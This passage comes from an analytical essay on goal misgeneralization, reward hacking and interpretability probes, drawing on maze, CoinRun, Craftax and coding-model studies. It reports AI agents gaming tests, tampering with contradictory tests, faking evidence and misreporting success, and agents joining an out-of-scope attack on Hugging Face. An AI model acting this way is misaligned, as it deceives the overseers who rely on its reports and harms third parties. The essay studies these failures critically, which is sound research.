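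These signals are reliable only when the cheese is in the training region. In those mazes, when channel 73 was highly active at the decision square, the cheese was to the right 98 percent of the time. When the cheese was outside the region, the same level of activity meant that the cheese was to the right only 33 percent of the time, and in the remaining cases the corner was to the right. The final layers respond to the channel in the same way in both conditions, and the agent went right 98 percent of the time in both. According to the post, this contrast is probably exaggerated, because decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese when it is in the training region.

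To test whether the agent's moves depend on channel 121, the project's author set the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up rarely helps. The agent found the cheese in 52 percent of the mazes, compared with 40 percent before the change. It succeeded only with the change in 157 mazes and only without it in 35, so McNemar's test gives

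$$\frac{(157-35)^2}{157+35}\approx 77.5,$$

far above the usual threshold of 3.84. The published percentages add up to 98 instead of 100, but a gap of that size couldn't account for the difference.

The edit wouldn't be a good general repair, because the channel is useful whenever the cheese really is up. But it helps to locate the failure. By the last convolutional layer, a signal that indicated the direction of the cheese in training may already point to the corner. A new final layer would then have to compensate for misleading inputs, which it might be able to do because many channels carry information about direction. With 16 of the most important ones set to zero in one maze, the agent would still have gone to the cheese.

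The post offers what it calls a wild guess about how the network ended up this way. The agent may have first learned to go to the corner and then begun learning to go to the cheese. Training may have stopped once the agent scored perfectly, before the earlier habit had disappeared. This would resemble Qiu and colleagues' finding that networks keep a spurious feature after learning the core one.

### A CoinRun agent that seemed not to represent the coin

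Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied whether an agent could avoid pursuing the wrong goal by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. They trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels, with the coin at the far right, and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on the expert's levels and let the expert choose the move whenever the first agent asked for help.

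With one set of methods, the agent requested help when its action probabilities showed that it was uncertain. This mostly happened at the far right wall, after the agent had missed the coin. Another method used an anomaly detector, a program trained to recognize unusual inputs, on the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer. With this method, the agent requested help throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no connection between the requests and the appearance of a misplaced coin. The method did about as well as requesting help at random.

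They then trained two helper policies directly on levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, a helper chose between the first agent's move and the expert's. One helper received the screen as input, and the other received only the first agent's internal features. The helper with the screen chose the expert's move 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper with the features chose the expert's move 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent. It tended to do so near ledges.

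Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. They suggest more generally that PPO, the reinforcement learning method they used, fails to capture parts of the world that aren't immediately relevant to reward.

The experiment can't support so strong a conclusion. The helper was trained to earn reward, and it could do this well without detecting coins. Coins were often on ledges in its training levels, so it could ask the expert for help near ledges, which the paper calls an excellent strategy. Both helpers far outperformed every other method of asking for help. Even if the agent's features contained the coin's exact position, the helper might have had little to gain from learning to use it.

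If a helper responds to coins, the features must contain information about them, because the helper has no other input. The features may still contain that information even if the helper doesn't respond.

The two percentages for the second helper don't show that it responded to coins either. They differ by a factor of two, so its requests were related to whether a coin was present. But the screens with a coin may also have differed from those without one in their number of ledges or their location in the level.

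The choice of layer could also matter, because an earlier layer could contain the coin's position even if the second-to-last layer doesn't. The second-to-last layer comes just before the scores for the moves, and an agent that runs right regardless of the coin has little use for the coin's position at that point. In the maze agent, the clearest signs of the cheese were about halfway through the network.

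Trinh and colleagues didn't train a probe to predict the coin's position, though that would have tested the claim more directly. Such a test would need to cover several layers and include an agent trained without visible coins as a baseline. Their experiments do show that this agent's late features didn't make a misplaced coin stand out, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping such an agent will detect in time that something is wrong.

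### Coin features in another CoinRun agent

The agent in *Understanding RL Vision* was also trained on levels that always had the coin at the end, and its network did contain a feature that responded strongly to coins. The researchers found this feature in the third of five convolutional layers. They ran a few thousand screens through the network and looked for a small number of activation patterns that could be combined to approximate the rest.

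The researchers also estimated how much each feature contributed to the critic's prediction of reward, and found that the coin feature generally raised it. In one level, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall. The network mistook it for a coin, and the critic's estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single time step.

The estimate is roughly the probability of success, reduced by a factor of 0.999 for every step still to go. If success were certain, 95 percent would mean that the agent was about 51 steps from the coin and 98 percent that it was about 20 steps away, because

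$$0.999^{51}\approx 0.95 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.999^{20}\approx 0.98.$$

The false coin therefore had about the same effect as moving the end of the level 30 steps closer. This suggests why a network might represent coins even if they never help it choose a move. A coin signals that the level is nearly over, which helps predict reward.

Despite this feature, the network still runs past misplaced coins to the end of the level. It is perhaps the closest CoinRun equivalent of a classifier that detects the bird but answers according to the background. It also shows that an agent trained with PPO on levels with a fixed coin can learn coin features, although Trinh and colleagues could still be right about their own agent. The network in *Understanding RL Vision* had an unusual design, with few convolutional layers, which the researchers chose partly to make its features easier to find.

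The feature may also be less specific than its name suggests. It responded to a white square in the top left of the screen, which indicates that the character is running right at full speed. Since the false coin was next to a wall, as real coins were in training, the feature may partly detect a coin's usual surroundings.

The effect on the critic is ambiguous too, because coins and long walls always appear together at the end of a level. If the estimate should rise by 2 percent there, the network could add 1 percent for each, or add 3 percent for the coin and subtract 1 percent for the wall. When Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the screen influenced their own agent's critic, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

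None of this shows whether the coin feature affects the character's moves. The researchers did test that for some obstacles. If $v$ is the direction in activation space that represents buzzsaws, then multiplying the activations by

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes their component along $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. The researchers built this step into the weights of the next layer. The share of levels that the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised it to 32.20 percent, so the network must also have detected buzzsaws in some other way. The same edit to the coin feature, tested in levels with misplaced coins, would show whether the agent's moves depend on it at all.

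### When an agent has a reason to represent the object

The difference between the two games may arise because an agent represents the intended object when training made the object's position matter. In the 5×5 version of the maze, the cheese was only occasionally in the corner square, so an agent that walked to the corner and stopped would often have missed it. In CoinRun, an agent that kept going right would always reach the coin. This is a hypothesis, because the two agents also play different games and the researchers examined them with different methods.

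The other maze agents provide some support. Mini and colleagues report that the 1×1 and 2×2 versions didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region, so they left them out of their comparison. The cheese's position never varied in the 1×1 version, and the variation in the 2×2 version hardly mattered. According to *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, the corner square is always open and the square diagonally next to it is always a wall. The agent has to pass through one of the other two squares to reach the corner, so the cheese is either on its route or one step beyond the corner.

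These results describe only behaviour, so the 1×1 and 2×2 agents might represent cheese without pursuing it. A direct test would be to look for cheese-tracking channels in all fifteen versions. The versions share a design and a game, so differences between them would be much easier to interpret than differences between a maze agent and a CoinRun agent.

Further support comes from Langosco and colleagues, who improved their agents' performance by moving the coin in 2 percent of CoinRun's 100,000 training levels. The agents had to detect the coin to go for it, so about 2,000 levels in which its position mattered were enough for the network to learn to use it.

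But this doesn't show that agents trained only with fixed coins lack a representation of the coin. The extra levels may have taught the network to detect coins, or they may have connected its moves to a coin feature that would have formed anyway. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by training some agents with visible coins and others without, then comparing how fast each group learns from such levels.

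*Understanding RL Vision* found a coin feature even though the coin was always at the end of the level, which counts against a strict form of the hypothesis. I think a weaker form is more plausible, in which an agent tends to represent an object when information about it improves the agent's moves or its predictions of reward, and nothing simpler supplies the same information. In CoinRun, the end wall predicts reward about as well as the coin does, so some networks might develop a coin feature while others rely on the wall. Similarly, image classifiers trained on data with a perfect shortcut learn some core features and miss others.

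*Understanding RL Vision* proposes a related "diversity hypothesis", which holds that interpretable features tend to form when the training environment varies enough at the corresponding level of detail. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the interpretable features were mostly object detectors. The researchers judged an average of 20 percent of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, compared with about 84 percent in agents trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and the article calls the hypothesis "highly unproven". If the hypothesis is right, an agent could form a coin feature as part of learning to recognize objects in general, even if the coin's position never mattered.

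Even when position does matter, an agent only has to represent the object well enough to find it. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in random places, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze and traced the preference to the agents' reliance on one colour channel of the image to detect the object. Such an agent can locate the yellow line in every training maze, but it could be representing something closer to "a patch of this colour". The network channels that track the cheese could also be representing something simpler than cheese.

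### Looking for goals in a Craftax agent

An agent in a more complicated game has to switch between goals, and it may represent the one it is currently pursuing. The blog post *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to find such representations and use them to redirect an agent. The agent was a network of about 5 million parameters that played Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters.

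The researchers trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict goals it might be pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw description of the game that the agent received as input. Adding the directions the probes found to the agent's activations didn't make it pursue other goals. The researchers concluded that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals.

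The probe results are weak evidence for that conclusion. A player's surroundings and inventory often make it clear what to do next, so a probe on the input can predict the likely goal even if the agent also represents it. With a baseline this accurate, we can't learn much from the comparison either way. The failed steering is better evidence, although a direction that predicts a goal well may not be the one the network uses to pursue it.

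The researchers had more success editing the agent's weights. They fine-tuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps on new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, while penalizing large changes to the weights. They then copied the most-changed weights back into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned copy on the new task.

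The agent seems to have separate sets of weights tied to particular goals, which act more like reflexes than like long-term planning. Other agents may work differently. *Searching for Goals* mentions research by Taufeeque and colleagues and by Bush and colleagues on an agent that plans internally by searching both forwards and backwards. However, that agent's game offers no practical way to give it a different goal.

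It is hard to tell how much of the cow-hunting was there before the fine-tuning. Most of the new rewards were for things the agent already had reason to do in ordinary play, so the new weights probably strengthened existing behaviour at least partly. But 50 million steps is a lot of training, and even a few thousand weights could store something new. Repeating the procedure on a task the original agent never had reason to perform would provide a baseline. If just as few weights were enough for that task, the cow-hunting result would be weak evidence about goals the agent already had.

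## Language models that exploit a reward while recognizing the real task

The maze and CoinRun agents went wrong despite training on correct rewards, whereas in reward hacking, also called specification gaming, the training reward itself is faulty. If developers reward a coding model for passing an incomplete set of tests, a program that passes them without solving the problem earns as much reward as a real solution and may be easier to write. More training on the same reward can then make the failure worse.

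A language model that reward hacks a programming task may think that its program solves the problem, or it may recognize that the program doesn't and submit it anyway. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from the AI testing organization METR, points out that ignorance of the intended goal could explain older cases. For instance, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or what its designers intended. A modern language model, by contrast, can usually describe what its developers want when researchers ask.

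The two failures can also occur together. METR's tests don't train the model, so a model that cheats on them gets no reward for it and is probably carrying over something it learned in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies one possibility, reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues note that such a model could misgeneralize even if the grader were perfect, because it might behave differently where nobody grades it.

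### What a coding model learned before it began to hack

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) tracked Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an openly available coding model, as it trained on about 3,200 programming problems with a faulty reward. The reward $R$ was the share of an incomplete set of tests that a program passed, and the testing software had three weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the problem. The model saw only the problem statements. Beigi and colleagues also scored each program on a complete set of tests, but did not use this score, $R^*$, in training. They counted a program as a hack if $R$ was at least 0.8 and $R^*$ was below 0.1.

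They looked for three abilities in the model: judging whether a program solves the task, predicting whether the incomplete tests would accept it, and reasoning about how to exploit the difference. They measured each ability in three ways:

- Reasoning traces: two other language models read the reasoning that the model wrote before each solution and scored it from 0 to 5 for signs of each ability.
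- Direct questions: Beigi and colleagues showed the model a problem and a finished program. They asked whether the program was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether anything could let it pass despite being wrong. The same two judges scored the answers.
- Activations: they recorded the model's activations at the end of each question, just before it began to answer.

They used the same finished programs throughout training, so changes in the answers came from changes in the model. To measure agreement, they reduced each score in a sample of 600 to high or low. The two judges agreed with each other on 94 percent of these scores and with human annotators on 92 percent.

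The abilities appeared in order, all of them well before the model hacked regularly:

| Ability | Training step at which it appears in activations | Training step at which it appears in answers to direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting the tests | 43 | 47 |
| Reasoning about exploits | 96 | 103 |

At first, training made the model better at the real task. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100, then fell to 12 percent, while its pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 86 percent. Sustained hacking began near step 164, when at least a quarter of the model's programs were hacks in two evaluations in a row. By the end, about 65 percent were hacks.

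Over the same period, the model became much more likely to say that a hacked program was wrong. At step 40, it defended 82 percent of the hacked programs in the fixed set as correct and acknowledged that 11 percent were wrong. At step 200, it defended 14 percent and acknowledged that 74 percent were wrong. One series of reasoning traces shows a similar change in how the model described its own exploit. At step 40, it presented the exploit as a solution, and at step 80, it expressed doubt about whether the exploit counted. At step 140, it wrote that the exploit wasn't solving the problem and added, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit."

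Taken at face value, these results mean the model got better at recognizing failure on the real task while getting worse at doing the task.

### Whether the model's verdicts were right

The judges gave a high "judging correctness" score to any clear assessment of whether a program solved the task, even a wrong one. Step 27 therefore marks the point where the model began to give clear verdicts, though not necessarily accurate ones. At step 40, it was still defending most of the hacked programs as correct.

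The rise from 11 to 74 percent is better evidence of knowledge, since "wrong" is the correct verdict on a hacked program. But these figures cover only hacked programs, and a model that had become more likely to call any program wrong would show the same rise. A fuller evaluation would also measure how often the model rejects programs that pass the complete tests.

Some of the knowledge may also have come from the questions themselves. Direct questions revealed more reasoning about exploits than the reasoning traces did, and about 33 percent of what they revealed was missing from the traces. Beigi and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's written reasoning can understate what it has worked out internally. However, their question about exploits describes a program that passes limited tests while failing the task, and asks how it does so. A model could work this out when asked, without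 having thought of it while writing a program.

The same problem came up with the imagined language model that plays CoinRun and gives the right goal only when asked. The trace from step 140 avoids this problem because the model wrote its reasoning before submitting the hack. But the trace is only one example, and the 74 percent comes from programs that the experimenters supplied.

### What the activations add

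To find a direction in activation space for each ability, Beigi and colleagues took the model at step 200 and compared questions that led to high-scoring answers with questions that led to low-scoring ones. If $h_i$ is the activation vector at the end of question $i$, $P$ is the set of questions whose answers scored 4 or 5, and $N$ is the set whose answers scored 0 or 1, the direction is

$$v=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}h_i-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N}h_i.$$

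They then measured how far the activations for other questions pointed along $v$. This predicted high scores with an AUROC of 0.86 for judging correctness, 0.90 for predicting the tests and 0.85 for reasoning about exploits. It worked nearly as well on kinds of exploit left out when computing the directions, so the directions aren't specific to the kinds used to compute them. Directions computed from shuffled scores did little better than guessing.

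These controls leave an ambiguity, because the scores come from the answers the model was about to give. Suppose the model is about to write a confident explanation of why a program fails. Its activations might represent the program's flaw, or they might only represent the kind of answer that comes next, and $v$ would predict the score equally well in either case. The experimenters could separate the two by using the complete tests as labels and looking at programs the model judges wrongly. If the activations indicated the truth in those cases, they would contain information missing from the model's answer.

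The directions also picked out cases where the model's answer to a direct question showed signs of an ability but its reasoning trace did not. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information beyond what the model wrote in its reasoning. But they computed the directions from answers to direct questions, so we'd expect the directions to succeed in these cases even if they only predict the answer.

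They also call the activations the earliest signal, because each ability appeared there four to seven steps before it appeared in the answers. A lead that small depends on where the experimenters set the threshold on each of two different scales.

The strongest evidence from the activations comes from an intervention in which Beigi and colleagues removed the activations' components along all three directions, much as the CoinRun researchers removed their agent's representation of buzzsaws. The share of hacks fell by 26 percentage points, more than it did when random directions were removed. The model's accuracy on ordinary programming problems without the faulty tests fell only from 61 to 59 percent. Adding the directions made hacking more common.

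The directions came from questions about finished programs but also affected the programs the model wrote, so answering those questions and writing programs probably use some of the same internal mechanisms. This counts against the idea that everything the questions measured arose only when the model was asked.

But the model didn't start solving the problems it would have hacked. Ordinary failures rose, and programs that passed the incomplete tests while solving part of the real task became rarer. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the directions affect behaviour aimed at the tests, but they don't consider removing them a clean remedy. The 26 points come from removing all three directions together, so we can't tell whether removing the judgement of correctness contributed. A model might hack less just because it could no longer predict the tests.

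### Changing the reward partway through

Beigi and colleagues copied the model at about step 180, when 40 percent of its programs were hacks, and continued training the copies on different rewards. When they closed two of the three weaknesses, the model switched to the remaining one, which then accounted for 85 to 91 percent of its hacks. If the model had only memorized a trick, closing the weakness behind that trick should have stopped the hacking. The model's answers about the remaining exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before it used that exploit more often.

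Another copy of the model was trained on the correct reward. Hacks fell from 40 to 6 percent of its programs within 20 steps, and later to 3 percent. The share of programs that did well on both sets of tests recovered towards 49 percent. The correct reward may have taught the model something, but the recovery was too quick for it to have relearned programming from scratch, so it hadn't lost its ability to do the real task while it was hacking.

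This copy still recognized exploits when asked. Beigi and colleagues measured the three abilities with one score, the share of hacked programs in the fixed set for which the model's answers clearly showed all three. The score was about 0.74 when the model was copied and stayed near 0.73 under the correct reward. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the faulty reward, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original training.

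Retained knowledge of exploits probably accounts for only part of the speed-up, because the copy had also learned other things from its 260 steps of training on these problems that a fresh model lacks. A fairer baseline would be a model trained for 260 steps on the correct reward alone, then on the faulty one. Still, the experiment shows that good behaviour under a correct reward is poor evidence that a model has forgotten how to hack.

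The combined score also seemed to predict hacking before it became common. It passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Among saved versions of the model that hacked less than 5 percent of the time, a high score was followed 20 steps later by a hacking rate of 37 percent, compared with 5 percent after a low score. However, the versions with higher scores may also have come from later in training, and Beigi and colleagues don't report a comparison that holds the training step fixed.

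Models that were better at recognizing exploits didn't always use them more often. Beigi and colleagues repeated the training with other models. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest combined score, 0.82, and hacked 48 percent of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.78 and hacked 65 percent of the time. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.10 and hacked 8 percent of the time. Models may need some ability to reason about the tests to hack regularly in this setting, but that ability doesn't determine how often they hack.

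### Asking models whether they did what the user wanted

METR asked similar questions about hacks that o3, a widely used OpenAI model, had come up with by itself during tests on software development and AI research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, but it planned instead to retrieve the answer that the scoring software had already computed. METR asked ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

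The ten answers all concern one plan, so they show that o3 judged that plan consistently, but not that it recognizes hacks in general. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its hacks were in line with the user's intentions. This variation suggests that the question alone doesn't lead o3 to answer "no", and that o3 sometimes misunderstood what the user wanted or thought that finding loopholes was part of the challenge.

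METR also changed the instructions for one task. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned a hack in most of its 20 runs with each instruction. If o3 had hacked only because it didn't know that the user disapproved, these instructions should have reduced the hacking. When METR presented the task as helping scientists whose research had real-world consequences, o3 planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs, though METR thinks the model could probably tell that this scenario was contrived.

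The private reasoning of o3 supports the view that the model often recognizes what it is doing at the time. METR built a classifier for reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3. OpenAI then shared the 15 highest-scoring reasoning traces and 10 random ones with METR. METR's staff read them and confirmed that the flagged traces contained reasoning about hacks, similar to the explanations in o3's visible output.

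An agent can recognize a shortcut without recognizing that it violates the user's intent, and a measure of "awareness" may not distinguish the two. *BAITBENCH* (2026) put optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and tested seven agents. The agents didn't take the shortcut in 43 percent of runs. For the other runs, a language model judged whether the agent had shown awareness of the shortcut. Six agents showed awareness in at least 88 percent of these runs, while the seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed none in 47 percent of its 34 runs.

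One of the six, DeepSeek V4 Pro, showed awareness in 88.4 percent of its reward-hacking runs but explicitly questioned whether the shortcut was valid in only 1.1 percent. It described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed awareness in all of its runs and questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7 percent. The high awareness figures therefore don't show that the agents usually knew they were failing the intended task. But an agent can recognize that a shortcut is invalid without writing it down, so DeepSeek V4 Pro may have recognized this in more than 1.1 percent of its runs.

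### Training models to confess

A model may recognize a violation and deny it, because denial can earn more reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that removes this incentive. After answering a user, the model is instructed to write a confession, which lists what the answer should have achieved, states whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for its answer and also be rewarded for admitting that it cheated.

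OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model violated its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how honest it was. For example, if it had violated its instructions in 20 percent of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22 percent of those violations.

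According to OpenAI, nearly all of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. If so, this model admitted most of the violations it recognized, and a missing confession suggested that it hadn't recognized the violation.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge's scores for the letters became less accurate, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

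*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model didn't learn to deceive the judge in its confessions too. Suppose that on a hard programming problem an honest attempt has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a hack has a 50 percent chance of fooling the judge, so hacking earns more reward. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge half of the time. But it is easy to show how a hack worked, and if the judge accepts an honest admission more than half of the time, honesty earns more. When the judge can't tell whether a violation occurred, however, a claim of compliance may earn as much as an admission.

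A confession is also weak evidence of what a model knew while it was working. The model confesses after finishing its answer, so it may count the words for the first time then and discover the mistake. In the letter example, the model had already written in its reasoning that exact counts are hard to ensure and that its own might be approximate. We know from this reasoning, not from the confession, that it knew beforehand it might fail.

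Barak and colleagues point out that a model writing a confession has access to the activations from its original answer, including conclusions it never put into words. They suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own work with its confessions about another model's work, but had not yet run this test. If the model did better on its own work, that would be evidence that it was drawing on something it had already represented. Equal performance would suggest that it was only rereading the text.

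They did compare confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective, where earlier it had often said it was unsure. But confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50 percent, giving it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the threshold. To admit a wrong answer, a model must know whether it succeeded, but explaining its motive takes some knowledge of why it acted as it did.

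### Acting against a recognized intention

During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was supposed to attack a target program through one specified weakness, but many of the tasks were impossible to complete that way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents realized the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway because they thought it would help them find ways to cheat on the test and because they were generally inclined to help one another.

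The agents' attempts at concealment are further evidence that they knew the intended task. They had found a way to get the required answers without attacking the target programs as instructed. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read their records and reject such answers, so they looked for ways to fake evidence of a legitimate attack. Faking such evidence requires some representation of what a legitimate attack would look like. The agents used this knowledge without pursuing the goal it described, as the chess player models an opponent's plans without sharing them.

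Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents. These reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reading about. The review therefore better supports the conclusion that the agents generally recognized the attack as out of scope than the claim that each of the 700 did.

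Højmark and colleagues tested more directly whose wishes a model acts on when it has information about several. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards a certain coding style, $f$, while the developers prefer the opposite. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The difference in how often the copies use $f$ is the grader gap:

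$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{developers want } f).$$

If the first copy used $f$ in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap near zero, and a model that followed its developers would have a negative gap.

They applied this method to versions of o3 saved during a training run that contained no safety training. The grader gap grew as training went on, both when the grader's preference conflicted with the developers' and when it conflicted with the user's. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers, the gap stayed near zero. In a separate example, a late version was told to give a random odd number, but stray text in its input indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. It reasoned that it should choose an even number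 and returned 4.

The method measures what a model does with information the researchers supplied, so it doesn't show what the original model had already represented about its developers' wishes. But it does show that telling a model what its developers want may have little effect if the model has learned to give more weight to the grader. The same versions of o3 also came to depend more on the grader in honesty tests, where covertly breaking a rule was the only way to complete the task.

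In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B a software repair task with contradictory tests, so the only honest outcome was to report that the task was impossible. The model tampered with the tests in 97 percent of runs, although the instructions discouraged it. The researchers had also found a direction in the model's activations that distinguished stories about tasks going badly from stories about tasks going well, none of which involved cheating. When they subtracted a moderate amount of this direction while the model worked, cheating fell to 39 percent and the model spent longer trying honest repairs, but it still recognized that the tests were impossible to satisfy.

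The model recognized a contradiction in the tests, which isn't quite the same as recognizing that editing them was wrong. When it cheated, it often gave an excuse, such as a typo in the test. Even so, its understanding of the situation didn't determine what it would do.

Subtracting twice as much of the direction ended the cheating completely but damaged that understanding. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that its program had passed, even right after a message saying the tests had failed. An intervention can therefore stop a model from cheating by making it unable to tell that it is failing.

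## How a probe can mislead about what a model knows

The directions that Beigi and colleagues found in a coding model's activations may have tracked only the kind of answer the model was about to give. Similar doubts apply to any successful probe, because it may have learned the task from its training labels or may respond to something that merely accompanies the property it is meant to detect. A probe that fails can also mislead, because the model may hold the information in a form or place that the probe doesn't cover.

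### A probe that learns the task itself

A probe is a trained classifier, so part of its success may come from its own training and not from the network it examines. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A control task uses the same inputs as the real task but random labels. If the real task is to name each word's part of speech, the experimenter gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabels the text to match. "Walk" might then count as an adjective wherever it occurs. Grammar is no help with these labels, so the probe has to learn them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

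$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe could also do well on the real task by learning that "walk" is a verb, without using the word's role in the sentence. High selectivity makes this less likely. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than multilayer probes, at similar accuracy. Voita and Titov's probe on ELMo's word layer had negative selectivity because it was more accurate on random labels than on real ones.

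Low selectivity is harder to interpret, because a high score on the control task can reflect what the activations contain as well as what the probe can memorize. The task's random labels depend on which word is present, and a language model's activations contain that information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model itself instead of training a separate classifier. Its accuracy was 74.48 percent on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite.

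A control task for a game-playing agent could give each level a random label. A probe that predicted these labels correctly on new screens from the same levels would be recognizing the levels. A probe for coins could then succeed by memorizing which levels had a coin in view, so researchers would have to test it on levels that were not in its training data.

### Information that training never required

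A probe can decode a property from a network even if that property was of no use in training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was then the same in every example, much as the coin was always at the wall in CoinRun, so it couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained other networks on equally many ordinary pairs.

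They then probed all the networks for tense, using sentences in both tenses. Across four designs, the probes were 78.4 to 82.8 percent accurate on the networks trained only on the past tense and 80.4 to 82.9 percent accurate on the others, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The networks for which tense was useless therefore contained nearly as much information about it as the others did.

The rules that Ravichander and colleagues used to separate the sentences by tense agreed with the standard tense labels only 89 percent of the time, so the past-tense set probably included some present-tense sentences. But a second experiment suggests that most of the result came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When the networks started with random vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 75–84 percent to 60–63 percent.

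A probe that finds the intended goal in a language model could be detecting something the model learned in pretraining and retained through training on the task.

### Information that has no effect

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what they could decode from a network with what affected its answers. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, which it did with perfect accuracy. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a list of activations for each patch. It keeps one more list, called the CLS token, for the whole image and uses it to produce the answer.

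Huang and Chang found that a linear probe on a patch containing a shape could decode the total count with over 90 percent accuracy in the last layers. But when they replaced that patch's activations with those from an image with a different count, a technique called activation patching, the model's answer didn't change. Similarly, a probe could decode the count from the CLS token with about 90 percent accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing the token's activations changed the answer only in the final layers.

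This is partly because the answer comes from the CLS token, so the patches have few opportunities to affect it by the last layers. An accurate late-layer probe can therefore decode information that was useful earlier, or that the network has copied to a place where nothing later depends on it.

Another way to test whether a network uses information is to remove it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. The experimenter trains a linear probe and removes the component of the activations along the probe's direction, as the CoinRun researchers did to remove buzzsaws from their agent's activations. A new probe may still detect the property in what remains, so the experimenter repeats the procedure until linear probes fail, then checks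 whether the network's behaviour has changed.

If removing the information makes behaviour worse, that information probably contributed to the behaviour, although the removal may have erased other information too. If behaviour stays the same, the network may be using a second copy that the probes missed, much as the CoinRun agent could still detect some buzzsaws after the removal.

### A probe that responds to a correlate

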